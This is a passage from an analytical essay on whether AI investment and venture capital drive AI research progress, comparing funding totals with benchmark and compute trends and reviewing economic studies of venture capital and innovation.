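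Start-ups contributed less to the main tools of the period than universities and large companies did. Researchers mostly used free software such as Theano from Montreal, Caffe from Berkeley, TensorFlow from Google and PyTorch from Facebook. But GitHub, which raised $100 million of venture capital in 2012, hosted much of the code that researchers shared, and the start-up Hugging Face adapted BERT for PyTorch users within weeks of BERT's release.

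Investment in AI chip start-ups came too late to affect most of this research. Cerebras, one of the best-known, did not unveil its first chip until August 2019. In the meantime, researchers relied on Nvidia's graphics cards or, at Google, on chips the company had designed itself.

The influence of start-ups on large companies' spending is harder to judge. The bidding for DeepMind is consistent with such influence, and *Book review* suggests that Musk may have helped to prompt Google's offer by boasting about his investment to Google's co-founder Larry Page. But Google had started its deep learning group, Google Brain, in 2011, and Facebook opened its AI laboratory in December 2013, both well before the steep rise in start-up funding in 2017. Competition from start-ups probably raised researchers' pay and the price of small companies, but the AlexNet result and the usefulness of deep learning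 for search, speech and photographs gave large companies enough reason to invest.

Venture capital has a stronger claim to credit if we include investments made before 2012. Sequoia Capital was an early investor in both Nvidia, in 1993, and Google, in 1999. Without such investors, Nvidia might never have grown large enough to make the graphics cards used to train AlexNet, or Google to pay for the transformer research. Those investments took well over a decade to benefit deep learning, and neither appears in the AI totals for 2012 to 2018.

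## Funding and progress compared year by year

Between 2012 and 2018, AI investment and research progress mostly didn't speed up or slow down at the same time. Image recognition improved fastest in 2014 and 2015, the computing power used for the largest models jumped in 2016, and investment grew fastest in 2017. The period is too short to prove much, but the fall in funding after 2021 is a harder test of whether the two move together.

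### Image recognition, computing power and papers

Each program in the ImageNet contest could make five guesses per picture, chosen from 1,000 categories. Its error rate was the share of pictures for which all five were wrong. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), by the contest's organisers, gives the winning error rates below for 2010 to 2014. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the rate for 2015, and *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (2017), by Hu, Shen and colleagues, gives the rates for 2016 and 2017.

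The table also shows the training compute of one large model from most years, based on estimates in OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*. Compute is measured in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at a million billion operations per second. The investment figures are Stanford HAI's totals for corporate investment.

| Year | Winning ImageNet error (%) | Cut in error since previous year (%) | Training compute of a large model (petaflop/s-days) | Corporate investment ($ billion) | Growth in investment (%) |
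|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2 | | | | |
| 2011 | 25.8 | 9 | | | |
| 2012 | 16.4 | 36 | 0.006 (AlexNet) | | |
| 2013 | 11.7 | 29 | | 14.57 | |
| 2014 | 6.7 | 43 | 0.1 (VGG, image recognition) | 19.04 | 31 |
| 2015 | 3.57 | 47 | 0.3 (Deep Speech 2, speech recognition) | 25.43 | 34 |
| 2016 | 2.99 | 16 | 79 (Google's translation system) | 33.82 | 33 |
| 2017 | 2.25 | 25 | About 1,700 (AlphaGo Zero, board games) | 53.72 | 59 |
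| 2018 | Contest over | | | 79.62 | 48 |

The winners of the ImageNet image-recognition competition cut the error rate by more than 40 percent in both 2014 and 2015, while investment was growing by about a third a year. The 2015 winner, ResNet, made fewer errors than a trained person, who gets about 5 percent of the pictures wrong. After 2015, the error rate fell more slowly while investment grew faster.

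The slowdown probably had more to do with the contest than with the field, since programs had few errors left to eliminate and the contest ended in 2017. Progress on harder tests was still fast. Shoham and colleagues report that the best score on COCO, a test of outlining every object in a picture, rose 72 percent between 2015 and 2018. On GLUE, a set of language tasks released in May 2018, researchers had closed about half the gap between the first published score and human performance by October. Researchers keep replacing tests that have become too easy, so no single benchmark covers the whole period.

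Start-ups were involved in at least two winning ImageNet entries. Clarifai, a new company, won in 2013 with an entry that listed only its founder, Matthew Zeiler. Jie Hu, a member of the 2017 winning team, worked partly at Momenta, a Chinese driverless-car start-up. Most of the other winners came from universities or large companies.

#### How fast training compute grew

OpenAI estimated in 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, doubling every 3.4 months. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) used 123 models, compared with OpenAI's 15, and found a doubling time of about 5.7 months from 2012 to 2022. Some of that team later founded Epoch AI, which has since estimated growth of four to five times a year, a similar rate.

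These doubling times sound similar but imply very different growth. In a little over five years, compute grows 300,000-fold at OpenAI's rate and about 1,900-fold at the rate Sevilla and colleagues found. They attribute the difference to a jump in late 2015, when large companies began training models, starting with AlphaGo, that used about a hundred times as much compute as the existing trend. Multiplying the 1,900-fold growth by this hundredfold jump gives roughly OpenAI's total.

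The jump came at least a year before investment sped up, and the money for AlphaGo came from Alphabet's revenue. The compute used by typical models also didn't grow faster after investment increased. Sevilla and colleagues found that it doubled every 5.3 months from 2010 to 2016 and every 6.7 months from 2016 to 2022. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this isn't good evidence of a slowdown either.

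One reason may be that training a record-breaking model was still cheap compared with the investment totals. OpenAI believed that the largest training runs of 2018 used hardware costing less than $10 million, which is under 0.02 percent of corporate investment in 2017. A large company could still have afforded such a run if total investment had halved, although the salaries and failed experiments behind it cost much more.

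Training compute also understates some of the most important research, including the transformer in 2017. OpenAI estimated that the original transformer took 0.089 petaflop/s-days to train, less than VGG took three years earlier and about 1/20,000 of what AlphaGo Zero used.

#### What the paper counts add

The number of AI papers grew much more slowly than investment. Shoham and colleagues found that the yearly number of AI papers in Scopus, a database of academic publications, grew eightfold between 1996 and 2017, or about 10 percent a year, while the number of computer science papers as a whole grew sixfold. But the count depends heavily on the definition of AI. A broader search of Scopus found about twice as many papers as the AI Index had reported a year earlier, and a Chinese report that used another database found about twice as many again.

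Papers on neural networks increased by only 3 percent a year from 2010 to 2014, but by 37 percent a year from 2014 to 2017. Corporate investment grew by about 41 percent a year over the same three years. Investors and researchers may have been reacting to the same results. Academic researchers contributed to more than 80 percent of AI papers in each of the United States, Europe and China in 2017, so venture capital can't have paid for most of this growth directly.

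### The AI Vibrancy Index

The AI Index tried to combine academic and industrial trends into one number, the AI Vibrancy Index, which it described as a measure of the "liveliness" of the field. The first version, in the AI Index (2017), averaged three series, each divided by its value in 2000: the number of AI papers, enrolment in introductory AI and machine learning courses at Stanford, and venture capital for US AI start-ups. The 2018 version used 2010 as the base year and added enrolment at four more American universities.

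Although the three series had equal weights, venture capital had the most influence on the 2018 index. Suppose each series starts at 1 in the base year, and papers then double, enrolment quadruples and venture capital grows twelvefold. The index is the average of 2, 4 and 12, which is 6. Venture capital accounts for 11 of the 15 points of growth across the three series, or 73 percent. Another 10 percent rise in venture capital would raise the index by 0.4, compared with less than 0.07 for the same percentage rise in papers. Shoham and colleagues acknowledged that venture investment largely drove the index because it had grown the most.

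The result is also sensitive to errors in the base year. If a database later doubles its figure for venture capital in that year, the twelvefold growth in the example becomes sixfold and the index falls from 6 to 4, even though the figures for later years are unchanged. Revisions of this size happen, as the OECD's figure for 2012 shows. Using 2000 as the first base year was also unfortunate because it was the height of the dot-com bubble, when venture capital of all kinds was unusually plentiful.

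Sand Hill Econometrics supplied the investment figures from a private database, so readers couldn't check them. Many of the companies probably did little AI research. The AI Index examined a random sample of 109 of them and judged that 38 percent used AI systems without developing them.

The enrolment figures also had problems. Stanford's machine learning enrolment fell in the 2016 academic year, apparently because an extra spring course the year before had drawn students away from the autumn one. Several universities also told the AI Index that enrolment depended on how many places they could offer. VentureBeat noticed only two slight declines in the 2017 report, in venture investment and the Vibrancy Index. The index includes venture investment, so the two declines are hardly independent signs of a cooling field.

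The index cannot show that funding and research move together, because funding is one of its components. It also does not measure how well AI systems work. At best it shows how quickly interest in AI grew among students, authors and investors, and how much each group counts depends on the base year.

### What the correlations show

Two series that both grow steadily will be strongly correlated even if they are unrelated. For example, the balance of a savings account that pays 2 percent interest a year would have a correlation of 0.95 with Stanford HAI's investment total between 2013 and 2018, where 1 is a perfect match. This would be significant under the usual statistical test, which treats each year as independent evidence and does not account for the shared upward trend.

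Private investment in AI companies rose from 2013 to 2017 while ImageNet error fell. The correlation between their logarithms, which turn steady percentage growth into a straight line, is −0.95. This is little evidence of a link between them, because anything that grew steadily over those years, such as the balance of a savings account, would also correlate strongly with the falling error.

A fairer method is to compare yearly changes and see whether years of unusually fast growth in one series match those in the other, perhaps after a delay. The investment totals for 2013 to 2018 give only five such changes: 31, 34, 33, 59 and 48 percent.

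With *n* pairs of changes and a correlation of *r*, the standard test calculates

*t* = *r* √(*n* − 2) / √(1 − *r*²).

With five pairs, a correlation must exceed 0.88 to be significant at the 5 percent level (*t* > 3.18). A moderate correlation of 0.5 would need about 16 yearly changes to be significant. If the true correlation were 0.6, we would detect it with five years of data only about one time in five. So not finding a significant correlation would be weak evidence that no link exists.

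Passing the test wouldn't prove much either. The first three changes in investment are almost identical, so the test mostly compares the years before 2017 with 2017 and 2018. Anything that grew faster in those two years than before would seem related to AI investment. For example, a series that rose 10 percent a year for three years and 20 percent a year for the next two would have a correlation of 0.95 with AI investment and pass easily.

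The ImageNet contest ended in 2017, so only four of its yearly improvements can be matched with investment growth in the same year. The correlation between improvement and investment growth is about −0.4, so investment tended to grow faster in years when ImageNet error fell less. With only four pairs, however, the true correlation could be anywhere from strongly negative to strongly positive.

Matching each improvement with investment growth one year later gives five pairs and a correlation of −0.80. The correlation is much more likely to be negative because ImageNet had become too easy by 2016, shortly before the investment boom of 2017, than because technical progress puts investors off.

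Trying more combinations of measures and delays would only make a false finding more likely. Someone who compared three measures of progress with three investment series, at delays of zero, one and two years, would make 27 comparisons. On average, more than one of them would pass a 5 percent significance test by chance.

Adding the years to 2025 gives 12 changes in investment and lowers the threshold to about 0.58, but it doesn't provide a benchmark that remained useful for all those years. Data on training compute cover a longer period, but compute growth looks fairly steady on a logarithmic chart, while yearly changes in investment have ranged from a fall of 30 percent to a rise of 130 percent. Investment this erratic can't have contributed much to steady growth in compute, unless only a small and stable part of the total affects it.

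### Which came first

AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in the autumn of 2012, and AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Corporate investment rose by $8.4 billion in 2016, then by $19.9 billion in 2017 and $25.9 billion in 2018. The largest increases came after both results, as we would expect if investors were following breakthroughs.

Most of the field's best image-recognition groups switched to deep learning about four years before investment growth jumped. According to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), AlexNet was the only deep learning entry in the 2012 ImageNet contest. The organisers report that the vast majority of entries in 2013 used deep neural networks. The contest attracted 24 teams that year, compared with 21 in the previous three years combined.

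A delay of more than four years is rather long for a simple reaction to AlexNet. AlphaGo fits the timing better, and investors may also have waited to see deep learning succeed in products. Stanford HAI's series starts in 2013, so we can't rule out an earlier surge that year.

The AI Index gave a different account in 2017, in which academic activity led at first, investors began to take notice around 2010, and by 2013 investors were the "drivers" of the steep rise in activity. Here "drivers" can only mean that investment was growing faster than papers and enrolment, because the AI Index didn't test whether investment caused the other two to grow. If investors did take notice around 2010, they can't have been responding to AlexNet. But the AI Index's list of AI companies included categories such as "predictive analytics" and "semantic web", so a large part of this early investment may have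 gone to older technologies.

The investment boom of 2017 and 2018 came too late to pay for AlexNet, ResNet or AlphaGo, which counts against the idea that it caused the best-known advances of the period. It could have contributed to later research, though GPT and BERT, the two landmark language models of 2018, relied on donations and Google's revenue respectively.

Breakthroughs came before the investment boom, but that doesn't show they caused it. A third factor can affect research sooner than investment. Cheaper graphics cards and larger datasets made deep learning work better, and a few years later they also made AI products more profitable. Investors might have put in just as much money without AlphaGo. Smaller investments, like the early ones in DeepMind, can also come before a breakthrough that then attracts larger ones.

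Economists use the Granger test to check whether past values of one series improve predictions of another beyond what the second series' own past provides. With five yearly changes, allowing for a one-year delay leaves four observations. The simplest version of the test estimates three quantities from them, so almost any data would appear to fit. Even with more years, the test would only show which series helps to predict the other. Establishing cause requires changes in funding that began for reasons unrelated to progress, and researchers studying the effects of venture capital look for such changes.

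### When funding fell and AI kept improving

AI investment peaked in 2021 and fell sharply over the next two years. This fall was worldwide, unlike China's steep decline after 2017. The figures below are in billions of dollars, and the venture capital figures come from the OECD.

| Measure | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | Change, 2021 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate investment | 360.7 | 253.3 | 201.0 | −44% |
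| Private investment | 145.4 | 113.0 | 104.3 | −28% |
| Acquisitions | 175.4 | 121.4 | 82.3 | −53% |
| AI venture capital | 257.3 | | 123.6 | −52% |

Acquisitions account for 58 percent of the fall in corporate investment. Most of that money would have gone to shareholders, so losing it may not have affected research much. The drop in private investment is more relevant. Estimates of its size differ, but even the smaller one, 28 percent, is a large fall after years of growth.

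AI systems improved rapidly over the same period. MMLU, a widely used test of the time, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics. DeepMind's language model Gopher scored 60.0 percent in December 2021, and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in March 2023. The share of wrong answers fell by about two-thirds in 15 months. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, OpenAI's Codex solved 28.8 percent in July 2021 and GPT-4 solved 67.0 percent. Some test questions may have leaked into the training data, but leaks are unlikely to explain such large gains on both tests.

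Anyone who used total investment to gauge research progress would have got the direction wrong for two years. Investors may have been responding to conditions outside AI. The US central bank raised its main interest rate from near zero to above 5 percent between March 2022 and July 2023, which made safe investments more attractive and risky ones less so. AI's share of all venture capital barely changed at first, slipping from about 32 percent in 2021 to 30 percent in 2022, which suggests that investors were cutting back on start-ups of every kind.

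This explanation is probably right, but the total is still a poor measure of research progress. If higher interest rates can nearly halve it while research speeds up, it reflects the state of financial markets as much as the state of AI. The explanation is also a problem for the view that funding causes progress. Interest rates began rising for reasons unrelated to AI, so the rise was close to the kind of outside change that should have slowed research if total funding mattered.

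Their better reply is that the leading laboratories never ran short of money. Venture capital for generative AI companies grew more than fivefold between 2022 and 2023, while funding for the rest of the AI sector was far below its 2021 level. Microsoft reportedly agreed to invest about $10 billion in OpenAI in January 2023, and Anthropic raised far more in 2023 than in 2021. Google and Meta could still pay for research from their revenue.

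This reply convinces me that money helps research, but it also implies that total investment is a poor guide to progress, because a few laboratories' budgets matter a great deal and most of the other tens of billions has little effect. It would then be better to predict progress from those few budgets, including the internal ones that deal databases leave out.

Investment was also a poor guide to training compute before the fall. In *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* (2021), Alex Lyzhov found that the compute used in the largest training run had less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, while corporate investment grew 4.5-fold over the same years. Research hadn't stalled, since OpenAI released its much more capable language model GPT-3 in 2020.

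The fall in funding could also have slowed progress after a delay. Companies often take a year or two to spend what they raise, and OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, too early for the downturn to have had much effect on it. A delayed effect should have slowed progress in 2024, but the best systems went from solving about 4 percent of the problems in SWE-bench, a test based on real software faults, in 2023 to about 72 percent in 2024. Private investment had recovered to $151.5 billion by then, slightly above its 2021 level, so any delayed effect may have been too brief to notice.

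## Studies of whether venture capital causes innovation

Venture capital seems to lead to more patents, according to several studies of American companies from the 1960s to the 2000s. Evidence that it leads to better technology is weaker, and none of the main studies is about AI. They are still useful here because most of them rely on changes in venture investment that had outside causes, which a comparison of yearly AI totals rarely isolates.

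### Why a simple comparison misleads

Investors' skill at choosing companies can be mistaken for an effect of their money. Suppose 100 start-ups want venture capital, and 20 of them will invent something valuable whether or not they get it. Investors judge companies fairly well and fund 20, including 10 of the future inventors. Half of the funded companies then succeed, compared with one in eight of the other 80. Venture capital appears to quadruple the chance of success, even though it had no effect.

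The same problem affects whole industries, because an invention can both attract investors and make further inventions easier. Hirukawa and Ueda (2011), in *Venture Capital and Innovation*, call this the "innovation-first" hypothesis, as opposed to "VC-first". Their example is the fall in the cost of computers, which opened the market to new manufacturers such as Apple and Dell. AlexNet may have had a similar effect. It gave start-ups a reason to raise money and researchers a better method, so funding and results could both have risen without either causing the other.

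*The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring* (Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend, 2016) points out that the ideal experiment would give venture capital to some companies at random and withhold it from others. Nobody has run such an experiment. Economists instead look for an instrument, meaning something that changes the amount of venture capital but can affect innovation only through that change. Critics of these studies usually argue that the instrument may affect innovation in other ways too.

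### The pension rule of 1979

The best-known instrument is a change in American pension rules. Pension managers had a legal duty to invest prudently, and many thought this ruled out start-ups until the US Department of Labor clarified in 1979 that it did not. Venture investment in manufacturing rose from $356 million in 1978 to $3.9 billion in 1983, in 2001 dollars, according to Hirukawa and Ueda's figures.

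Over the same five years, annual patent applications in those industries fell by 12 percent. Comparing the two totals would suggest that venture capital had reduced innovation, so *Assessing the Contribution of Venture Capital to Innovation* (Kortum and Lerner, 2000) compared 20 industries over three decades. The new pension money would mostly have gone to industries where venture capitalists already invested, such as computing. If venture capital increases innovation, patenting in those industries should have risen relative to the rest.

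Kortum and Lerner found that venture capital increased innovation. They estimate that it may have accounted for 8 percent of industrial innovations between 1983 and 1992, when it was equal to less than 3 percent of corporate research and development (R&D) spending on average. SSTI, a US non-profit that follows innovation policy, quotes a version of their paper in which a dollar of venture capital produces about three times as much patenting as a dollar of corporate R&D.

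These figures fit together. If *v* is the ratio of venture capital to R&D and each venture dollar has *b* times the effect of an R&D dollar, the share of innovation due to venture capital is, in the simplest case,

share = *bv* / (1 + *bv*).

With *v* at 3 percent and *b* at 3, the share is 0.09 / 1.09, or about 8 percent.

The main doubt is that patenting in the industries that gained most from the pension money might have grown faster than in others even without it. Venture capitalists were already investing in computing and biotechnology before 1979, perhaps because they could see that both were about to advance quickly. Other rules also changed at about the same time. In 1980 the Bayh–Dole Act let universities and small businesses keep the rights to inventions made with federal money, which probably mattered more in biotechnology than in, say, paper manufacturing.

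The estimate also depends on a deal database that later changed. In the newer data that Hirukawa and Ueda used, venture capital averaged 3.7 percent of R&D over the same ten years. They suspect that the database company had added old deals, mostly by funds that had survived. If venture capital still accounted for 8 percent of innovation, a venture dollar would have had about 2.4 times the effect of an R&D dollar, instead of three times.

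### Whether the money or the invention comes first

Patents can increase because companies apply for more of them, even if innovation doesn't increase. Hirukawa and Ueda's *Venture Capital and Industrial Innovation* (2008) tested this possibility by also looking at total factor productivity, the part of an industry's output that its workers, machines, energy and materials don't account for. It rises when companies put better technology to use. The effect of venture capital on patents persisted and grew stronger in the late 1990s, but venture capital had no detectable effect on productivity growth.

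Their 2011 paper examines whether venture capital comes before innovation or follows it. It covers 19 manufacturing industries from 1968 to 2001 and uses a version of the Granger test, which checks whether one series helps to predict another. The 34 years of data for each industry give the test far more observations than the handful of yearly changes in AI investment would.

Hirukawa and Ueda found that faster productivity growth tended to come before higher venture investment, especially in companies raising venture capital for the first time. This supports the view that innovation attracts venture capital. But first-round investment also predicted faster productivity growth two years later, which supports the view that venture capital causes innovation. Later rounds did not predict faster growth, although Hirukawa and Ueda had expected them to matter more because they fund companies that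 have already shown some promise.

Across all 19 industries together, Hirukawa and Ueda found little sign that changes in venture capital investment came before changes in patenting, or the reverse. But when they looked separately at the five industries with the most venture capital, they found that in four of them, a rise in first-round investment equal to one percent of R&D was followed a year later by roughly 3 to 5 percent fewer patent applications.

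The paper suggests several explanations. Entrepreneurs with plenty of money may make worse decisions, or investors may push companies to sell what they have already invented. Studies of German and Italian companies found something like the second, with sales growing quickly after a venture investment while patenting slowed. The paper's abstract reports little evidence that venture capital comes before innovation, but it would be fairer to call the results mixed.

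Productivity is also a poor measure of innovation in some industries. The US Census Bureau made a large effort to measure improvements in quality only for computers, where measured productivity grew by an average of 11.3 percent a year. In the drug industry it fell by 0.2 percent a year over 34 years, which would imply that drug companies made no progress, although they received $13.4 billion of venture capital in that time. AI would have a similar problem, because a better translation system that people use for free adds little to measured output.

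Investors who can see an invention coming will fund it before it appears in any statistics, so even if the money clearly came first, it might not have caused the invention.

### Investors who could fly direct

Bernstein and colleagues avoided the problem of selection by studying companies that investors had already chosen. They looked at new airline routes that made it easier for venture capitalists to visit those companies. For example, Anesta, a drug company in Salt Lake City, had an investor in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The fastest trip between them involved a stop in Chicago until 1988, when Delta introduced a direct flight from Boston.

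If visits help, Anesta's patenting should have increased by more than that of companies whose travel times had not changed. The estimate is a difference between two differences:

effect = (Anesta after − Anesta before) − (others after − others before).

If Anesta's yearly patents had risen by three and the other companies' by two, the estimated effect would be one patent a year. Bernstein and colleagues also allowed for booms in the cities at either end of the route. If another Salt Lake City company with no new flight had also started patenting more in 1988, the cause would probably have been something local.

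The study covers 22,986 venture-backed companies between 1977 and 2006. In 1,131 cases, a new airline route shortened the round trip between a company and its lead investor by an average of about two hours. The number of patents then rose by 3.1 percent, citations per patent by 5.8 percent, and the yearly chance of going public by one percentage point. Most of these effects appeared one to two years after the route opened, and none appeared beforehand. The results also held for routes that opened because two airlines had merged or an airline had built a new hub, events that a start-up could not have arranged.

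Bernstein and colleagues couldn't observe how often venture capitalists visited companies, so they surveyed venture capitalists who had studied at their universities. Of the 306 who replied, 83 percent agreed that they would visit a company more often if a direct flight became available. Only about one in seven of those invited replied, but passenger numbers between the cities also rose by about 15 percent after a new route opened.

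This is probably the most convincing evidence that venture capitalists affect what companies invent, but it measures the effect of their involvement, not of the amount they invest, because the companies already had their funding when the flights began. The effect was also small. The calculation adds one to each company's patent count before taking logarithms, so for a company that would otherwise have applied for none in a given year, an increase of 3.1 percent is about 0.03 of a patent, or one extra patent a year for roughly every 30 such companies.

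### Start-ups from hot and quiet markets

A funding boom could improve innovation by paying for ideas that investors would normally consider too risky. In *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) followed 12,285 American start-ups from their first early-stage investment, made between 1985 and 2004, until 2010. They compared start-ups first funded in quarters when investors backed many companies with those first funded in quieter quarters.

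| Measure | Hot quarters | Quiet quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Start-ups receiving first funding, per quarter | 213 | 95 |
| Average first investment ($ million) | 5.9 | 4.3 |
| Share that failed | 32% | 18% |
| Share that went public | 10% | 13% |
| Average value when going public ($ million) | 376 | 200 |
| Patents in first three years, companies that went public | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Citations per patent over three years | 8.4 | 5.5 |

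Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found that start-ups first funded in quarters with a lot of venture investment failed more often, but those that went public were worth more and had more patents. If investors had just become careless, the successes should have been worse too. They conclude that investors were backing riskier and more original companies.

The study uses the money raised by buyout funds five to eight quarters earlier as an instrument, to rule out the possibility that hot markets occur because unusually exciting technologies have just appeared. Buyout funds are private equity funds that take over established companies, and they have little interest in new inventions. But pension funds and endowments tend to decide how much to put into buyout and venture funds together, so when one kind of fund raises more money, the other usually does too. The differences between hot and quiet markets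 were larger when Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used only the variation in venture funding predicted by buyout fundraising.

The weak point is the assumption that buyout fundraising has no other connection with start-ups two years later. Cheap credit helps buyout funds, and it may also make venture investors more willing to take risks even if they have no more money to invest. The link between hot markets and failure is also less than half as strong, though still present, when companies first funded during the dot-com bubble, between 1998 and 2000, are excluded.

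The patent results cover only companies that went public, about 11 percent of the sample. Booms look less productive when the rows of the table are combined. For every 100 start-ups funded in hot quarters, those that later went public produced about 65 patents, compared with 70 for quiet quarters. Investors funded more than twice as many companies in a hot quarter, so the total number of these patents was still about twice as high, but total first-round funding was three times as high. The patents from hot quarters received more citations, so the extra money may have bought better inventions.

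The same investors backed riskier companies in hot markets than in quiet ones, so newcomers weren't the only cause of the pattern. But the more valuable successes came mainly from investors who had made at least five investments in the previous two years. Less experienced investors had more failures in hot markets, but their successes weren't clearly larger. If AI followed the same pattern in 2017 and 2018, much of the money that arrived late in the boom would have done little for research, even if the boom as a whole paid for some original work.

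### After a public offering or a sale

Going public could help or harm a company's research. *IPOs and Innovation* (Bernstein, 2012) explains that a listing makes capital easier to obtain but also exposes the company to stock market pressure and may lead employees to leave. Comparing listed companies with private ones wouldn't show which effect is stronger, because companies choose when to go public and may do so just after their best invention.

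*Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein 2015) instead compares companies that completed a public offering with others that applied for one and then withdrew. Its instrument is the movement of the NASDAQ, the stock exchange where many technology companies are listed, during the weeks when bankers collect orders for the shares. Suppose two similar software companies apply in the same year, and the market falls 10 percent while bankers are collecting orders for one of them. That company is more likely to withdraw and stay private, for reasons unrelated to its research.

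The quality of a company's own inventions declined after it went public. Skilled inventors left, and those who stayed became less productive. Andrews (2013), summarising an earlier version of the study for Stanford's business school, puts the decline at about 40 percent among nearly 2,000 companies. *Want your company to remain innovative?* (2015) describes a separate study in the *Journal of Marketing Research*, which found that companies introduced more innovations after going public, but more conservative ones.

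The decline in a company's own research overstates the loss to its field. Inventors who leave can continue their work elsewhere, and Bernstein found that newly listed companies hired new people and bought technology from outside. The result applies best to companies whose plans to go public could be disrupted by a few bad weeks on the stock market. It may not hold for an offering as large and eagerly awaited as Alibaba's. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a public offering as research funding, even when the company keeps the money.

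Acquisitions can stop research. In *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), Cunningham, Ederer and Ma studied drug projects whose owners had been bought by other drug companies. Buyers were less likely to continue developing a new drug if it would compete with one of their own, especially when they had few other competitors. They estimate that 5 to 7 percent of the acquisitions in their sample were made to end a rival project. Many of these were just small enough to avoid review by competition authorities.

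The drug industry suits this kind of study because each project has a separate record and must pass through known stages of testing. An AI start-up's product may disappear after the company is sold while its engineers build the same features into the buyer's software. The research would then appear to have ended even though it continued. The figure of 5 to 7 percent therefore can't be used to estimate how often large technology companies buy AI start-ups to remove competitors.

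### How far the results carry over to AI

The closest study of AI companies, *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence* (Montanaro, Croce and Ughetto, 2024), examines how much investors paid, not what the companies invented. Using deals from 2000 to 2019, it compares 5,235 investments in 2,689 AI companies with 9,215 investments in companies working on other digital technologies, such as robotics and cloud computing. AI companies raised significantly less per deal than similar companies in the other group.

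Montanaro and colleagues argue that investors found AI companies harder to evaluate and therefore risked less money on them. In support of this, the funding gap between AI companies and others was smaller for more mature companies, for more experienced investors and in countries with a more developed AI industry. Some AI companies may also have needed less money, since software is cheaper to build than robots. If the first explanation is right, the case for using investment to gauge research progress is weaker, because it depends on investors being able to judge the technology.

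#### Patents in a field that publishes

Most of the causal studies measure innovation with patents because patents have dates and owners, and the number of times later patents cite them gives some indication of their importance. Bernstein and colleagues cite research in which one extra citation per patent was associated with a 3 percent higher market value for the company. Among the companies in Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's sample that went public, 60 percent had applied for at least one patent within three years of their first funding.

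Patents are a much worse measure of AI research, because researchers usually announce new methods in papers and often release the code. Google did patent the transformer, but counting citations from later patents would miss most of its influence, which spread through papers and software.

In 2014, midway through the period, the US Supreme Court's decision in *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank* made many software patents harder to obtain and defend. The number of AI patents could therefore have changed after 2014 without any change in research. Comparing venture-backed companies with similar companies in the same field that had no venture backing would partly solve this problem, but comparing software with other industries would not.

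Patent counts could also exaggerate the importance of venture capital. A start-up may apply for patents to impress investors or to have something to sell if it fails, while a university laboratory working on the same problem only publishes. Citations help to correct for this, and Hirukawa and Ueda report that Kortum and Lerner found more citations to the patents of venture-backed companies than to other patents. But university research published without a patent would still not be counted.

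#### Applying the old estimate to AI

Kortum and Lerner's estimate gives implausible results for AI. KPMG put AI venture capital in 2016 at about $6 billion, and McKinsey estimated that companies spent roughly $18 billion to $27 billion on AI internally that year. Venture capital was therefore 22 to 33 percent of internal spending, around ten times the ratio in Kortum and Lerner's data. If a venture dollar still produced as much innovation as three R&D dollars, venture capital would have produced 40 to 50 percent of all AI innovation.

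Venture capital paid for only one of the ten landmark results of 2012 to 2018, and unlisted companies with outside investors produced about 12 percent of the notable models from leading organisations, even including later years. Landmark results and notable models are stricter standards than patents, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the three-to-one ratio does not apply to AI research. The first few venture dollars in an industry may contribute far more to innovation than later ones, and much of the money in AI went to selling products.

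Venture capital may also suit some kinds of AI work much better than others. *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation* (Lerner and Nanda, 2020) warns that only a very narrow band of innovations meets venture investors' requirements, and that a fairly small number of investors influence where much of the money goes. A company with a new way to find tumours in X-rays could promise a product within the life of a fund, but in 2014 a laboratory trying to build general AI usually could not. This may be one reason DeepMind's founders found it so difficult to raise money.

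A direct test on AI companies would need a better measure of research than patents. Notable AI models are the most obvious alternative, but there are too few of them. Bernstein and colleagues needed almost 23,000 companies to detect a 3 percent change in patenting. Only about 200 of the models on Epoch AI's list of notable models had appeared by the end of 2018, so even if start-ups had produced all of them, a 3 percent effect would amount to six models. Papers and shared code are more plentiful. Researchers could link them to individual companies and use buyout fundraising as the instrument, but they would still have to decide which papers mattered.

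## Models of how money becomes progress

The causal studies suggest that venture capital can increase innovation, but they don't show how much it would speed up progress in a field like AI. That depends on how much of the money reaches research and how much progress each extra dollar produces.

Tarn, the imaginary X-ray start-up, raised $30 million in its Series B round. Most of it pays for salespeople, support staff and rent, but suppose $6 million goes to research over two years. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a researcher or engineer working on a leading model costs about $330,000 a year, including taxes, benefits and shares. At that rate, six of them would cost Tarn about $4 million over the two years, leaving $2 million for computing power and labelled X-rays. Any new method would probably appear a year or two after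 the round, and Tarn might never publish it.

### How much faster research would go

Economists often describe research with an equation like this:

*g* = *A* × *R*^λ

Here *g* is the pace of progress, such as the percentage by which AI systems improve on some measure in a year. *R* is research input, which is the total that companies, universities and governments spend on AI researchers, computing power and data that year, adjusted for price changes. *A* is research productivity, or how much progress a given input produces in the current state of knowledge. The exponent λ (lambda) is between zero and one and determines how strongly the pace responds to extra input.

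If the exponent λ were 1, doubling the input would double the pace, but if λ is 0.5, the pace rises by only 41 percent, because the square root of 2 is about 1.41. An exponent below one is plausible because funders tend to back the most promising projects first and teams in a crowded field often duplicate each other's work.

If start-ups account for 20 percent of AI spending and their funding doubles while everyone else's spending stays the same, total input rises by 20 percent. With λ at 0.5, the pace rises by a factor of √1.2, or about 10 percent. The table shows the effect of the same doubling under other assumptions.

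| Start-ups' share of research spending | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| 20% | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| 50% | 11% | 22% | 36% |
| 80% | 16% | 34% | 55% |

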